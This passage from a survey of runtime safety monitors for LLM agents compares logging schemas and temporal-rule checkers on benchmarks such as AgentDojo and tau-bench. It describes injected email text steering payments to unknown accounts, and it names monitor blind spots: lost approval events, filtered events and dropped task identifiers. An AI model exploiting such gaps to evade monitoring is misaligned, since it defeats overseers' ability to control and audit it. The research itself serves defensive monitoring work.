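Kekatos and colleagues also measured what each kind of information contributes. They reduced the records of AgentDojo's banking runs to the type of each action, then restored one kind at a time.

| Record contains | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of action only | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| + recipient of the payment | 70.0% | 24.0% |
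| + the lookup that supplied the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| + identifier of the approval | cannot be evaluated | cannot be evaluated |
| + clock times and state | cannot be evaluated | cannot be evaluated |

If the record includes the recipient, the rule can allow payments to anyone already in the account's history. Suppose two runs both read the inbox, fetch past transactions and send money. One pays a supplier from the transaction list, and the other pays an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The tool names are identical, so a monitor must check the result of the second call to tell the runs apart.

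The drop from 44 to 24 percent is a change from 11 to 6 false alarms in 25 harmless runs. Across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the refined rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. Kekatos and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for this difference, but the refined rule can only remove alarms, so the size of the change, about 11 percentage points, is more informative.

Outside text can mislead a monitor that trusts everything in its record. The weakness that Kekatos and colleagues tested disappeared when the monitor accepted a recipient only from the answer to the agent's own lookup. The last two rows have no results because none of the 1,545 banking runs in the comparison contains an approval or a time.

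### Twelve fields for every event

For future benchmarks, they propose that each event carry twelve fields. The grouping below is by what each field contributes to a check.

| Question | Fields |
| --- | --- |
| What happened, and when? | timestamp, tool, action |
| Who did it, and to what? | actor, object, recipient |
| What permitted it? | approval identifier, session identifier |
| Where did the data come from? | source, trust domain |
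| What changed? | state before, state after |

The surveyed benchmarks supply the tool and the action, and partly supply the object and recipient. Kekatos and colleagues consider the fields easy to record because the program that runs the agent already has them at each call. They add that the fields alone are not enough, since an approval field stays empty if the user never gets a turn to approve.

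For a policy where each deletion needs its own approval, the most useful field to add to the log would be the approval identifier. If a deletion carries the identifier of an approval that isn't in the log, the log is incomplete. An empty identifier is weaker evidence, since the program may have failed to fill it in. Recording the state before and after each event can also reveal a gap. If a folder held ten files after one event and eight before the next, the log is missing a change that happened in between.

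However, the schema has no event number or gap marker. If the log loses both an approval and the deletion it authorized, and later events concern other files, the remaining entries look complete. Consecutive event numbers would expose the loss, but timestamps would not, because pauses between events are normal. An engineer who wants to judge real runs with this schema would benefit from adding an event number as a thirteenth field.

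### Other temporal monitors and the records they need

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and finds that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. Several recent systems use temporal logic to cover longer histories, and they differ in how much information they require about each step.

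*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a system, based partly on ideas from the process language Declare, that records each step of an agent's run as a tool name, its arguments, its result and its position in the run. The same rules can score a finished run or block a call before it happens. The system checks rules such as "every search is eventually followed by a citation" only at the end of the run. Another rule requires every file path, identifier and number in the final answer to appear in some tool result. This rule needs complete results, because a well-supported answer could look invented if the log cut off a long one.

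ContrAgent also reads the model's input and output text, the user's permissions, and counters such as the number of refunds so far. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives each contract two parts, an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a requirement on the agent. If the assumption fails, the agent is not at fault. A formula has one of four values until a run ends, as in the monitoring of unfinished business cases.

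For τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that can be checked from tool names, arguments and call order, and left out those that need facts from the customer database. One of the 37 forbids the agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. The record is enough to check this rule completely, and Claude 3.7 broke it in 97 to 99 percent of the runs that the benchmark counts as successful.

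Xiao and colleagues also tested ContrAgent on R-Judge, where its rules caught 87.0 percent of unsafe records and 97.0 percent of its alarms were correct. Kekatos and colleagues had caught 23.6 percent with five general rules, and concluded that most of the harm in R-Judge lies in the meaning of the text, which rules about the structure of a run cannot detect. ContrAgent's result casts some doubt on that conclusion, but the comparison is uneven. Xiao and colleagues derived their rules from R-Judge's own list of risks and could match patterns in messages, while the five general rules use mainly tool names.

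Some rules depend on facts missing from the call history. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, where the conversation may never mention how the customer paid. The paper's system, Agent-C, therefore queries the shop's database before each call and passes the answer to an SMT solver, along with the earlier calls and results. If the call would break a rule, the model has to generate another. On τ-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4 percent of cases without Agent-C and in all cases with it. An auditor who replays the log later cannot reliably repeat this check, because the database may have changed. The state fields in the twelve-field schema would preserve the payment method if the program stored it there.

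The last column of the next table gives a rule about deletions that each kind of record could settle.

| Monitor | Record it reads | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General rules of Kekatos and colleagues | Tool names within each run | An approval call came before the deletion |
| AgentLTL | Name, arguments, result and position of each call | The approval call named the same file |
| ContrAgent | Calls, results, messages, permissions, counters | The user wrote "yes", and at most five deletions followed |
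| Agent-C | Calls, results and the current state of the tools | The file belonged to the person who approved |
| AgenticRV | Events with times and, where available, task identifiers | The approval was for this task |

Ferrando's AgenticRV collects events from different agent frameworks and gives each monitor only the data it needs. This filtering can change a verdict. For example, if an approval is valid for the next six events and the filter drops routine diagnostic events before the monitor counts them, an expired approval may still look valid. Removing the task identifier can also change a verdict, because an approval for one task can then be mistaken for an approval of another.

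When events fail to reach a monitor, AgenticRV marks that monitor as out of sync with the run so that later decisions do not rely on its outdated state.
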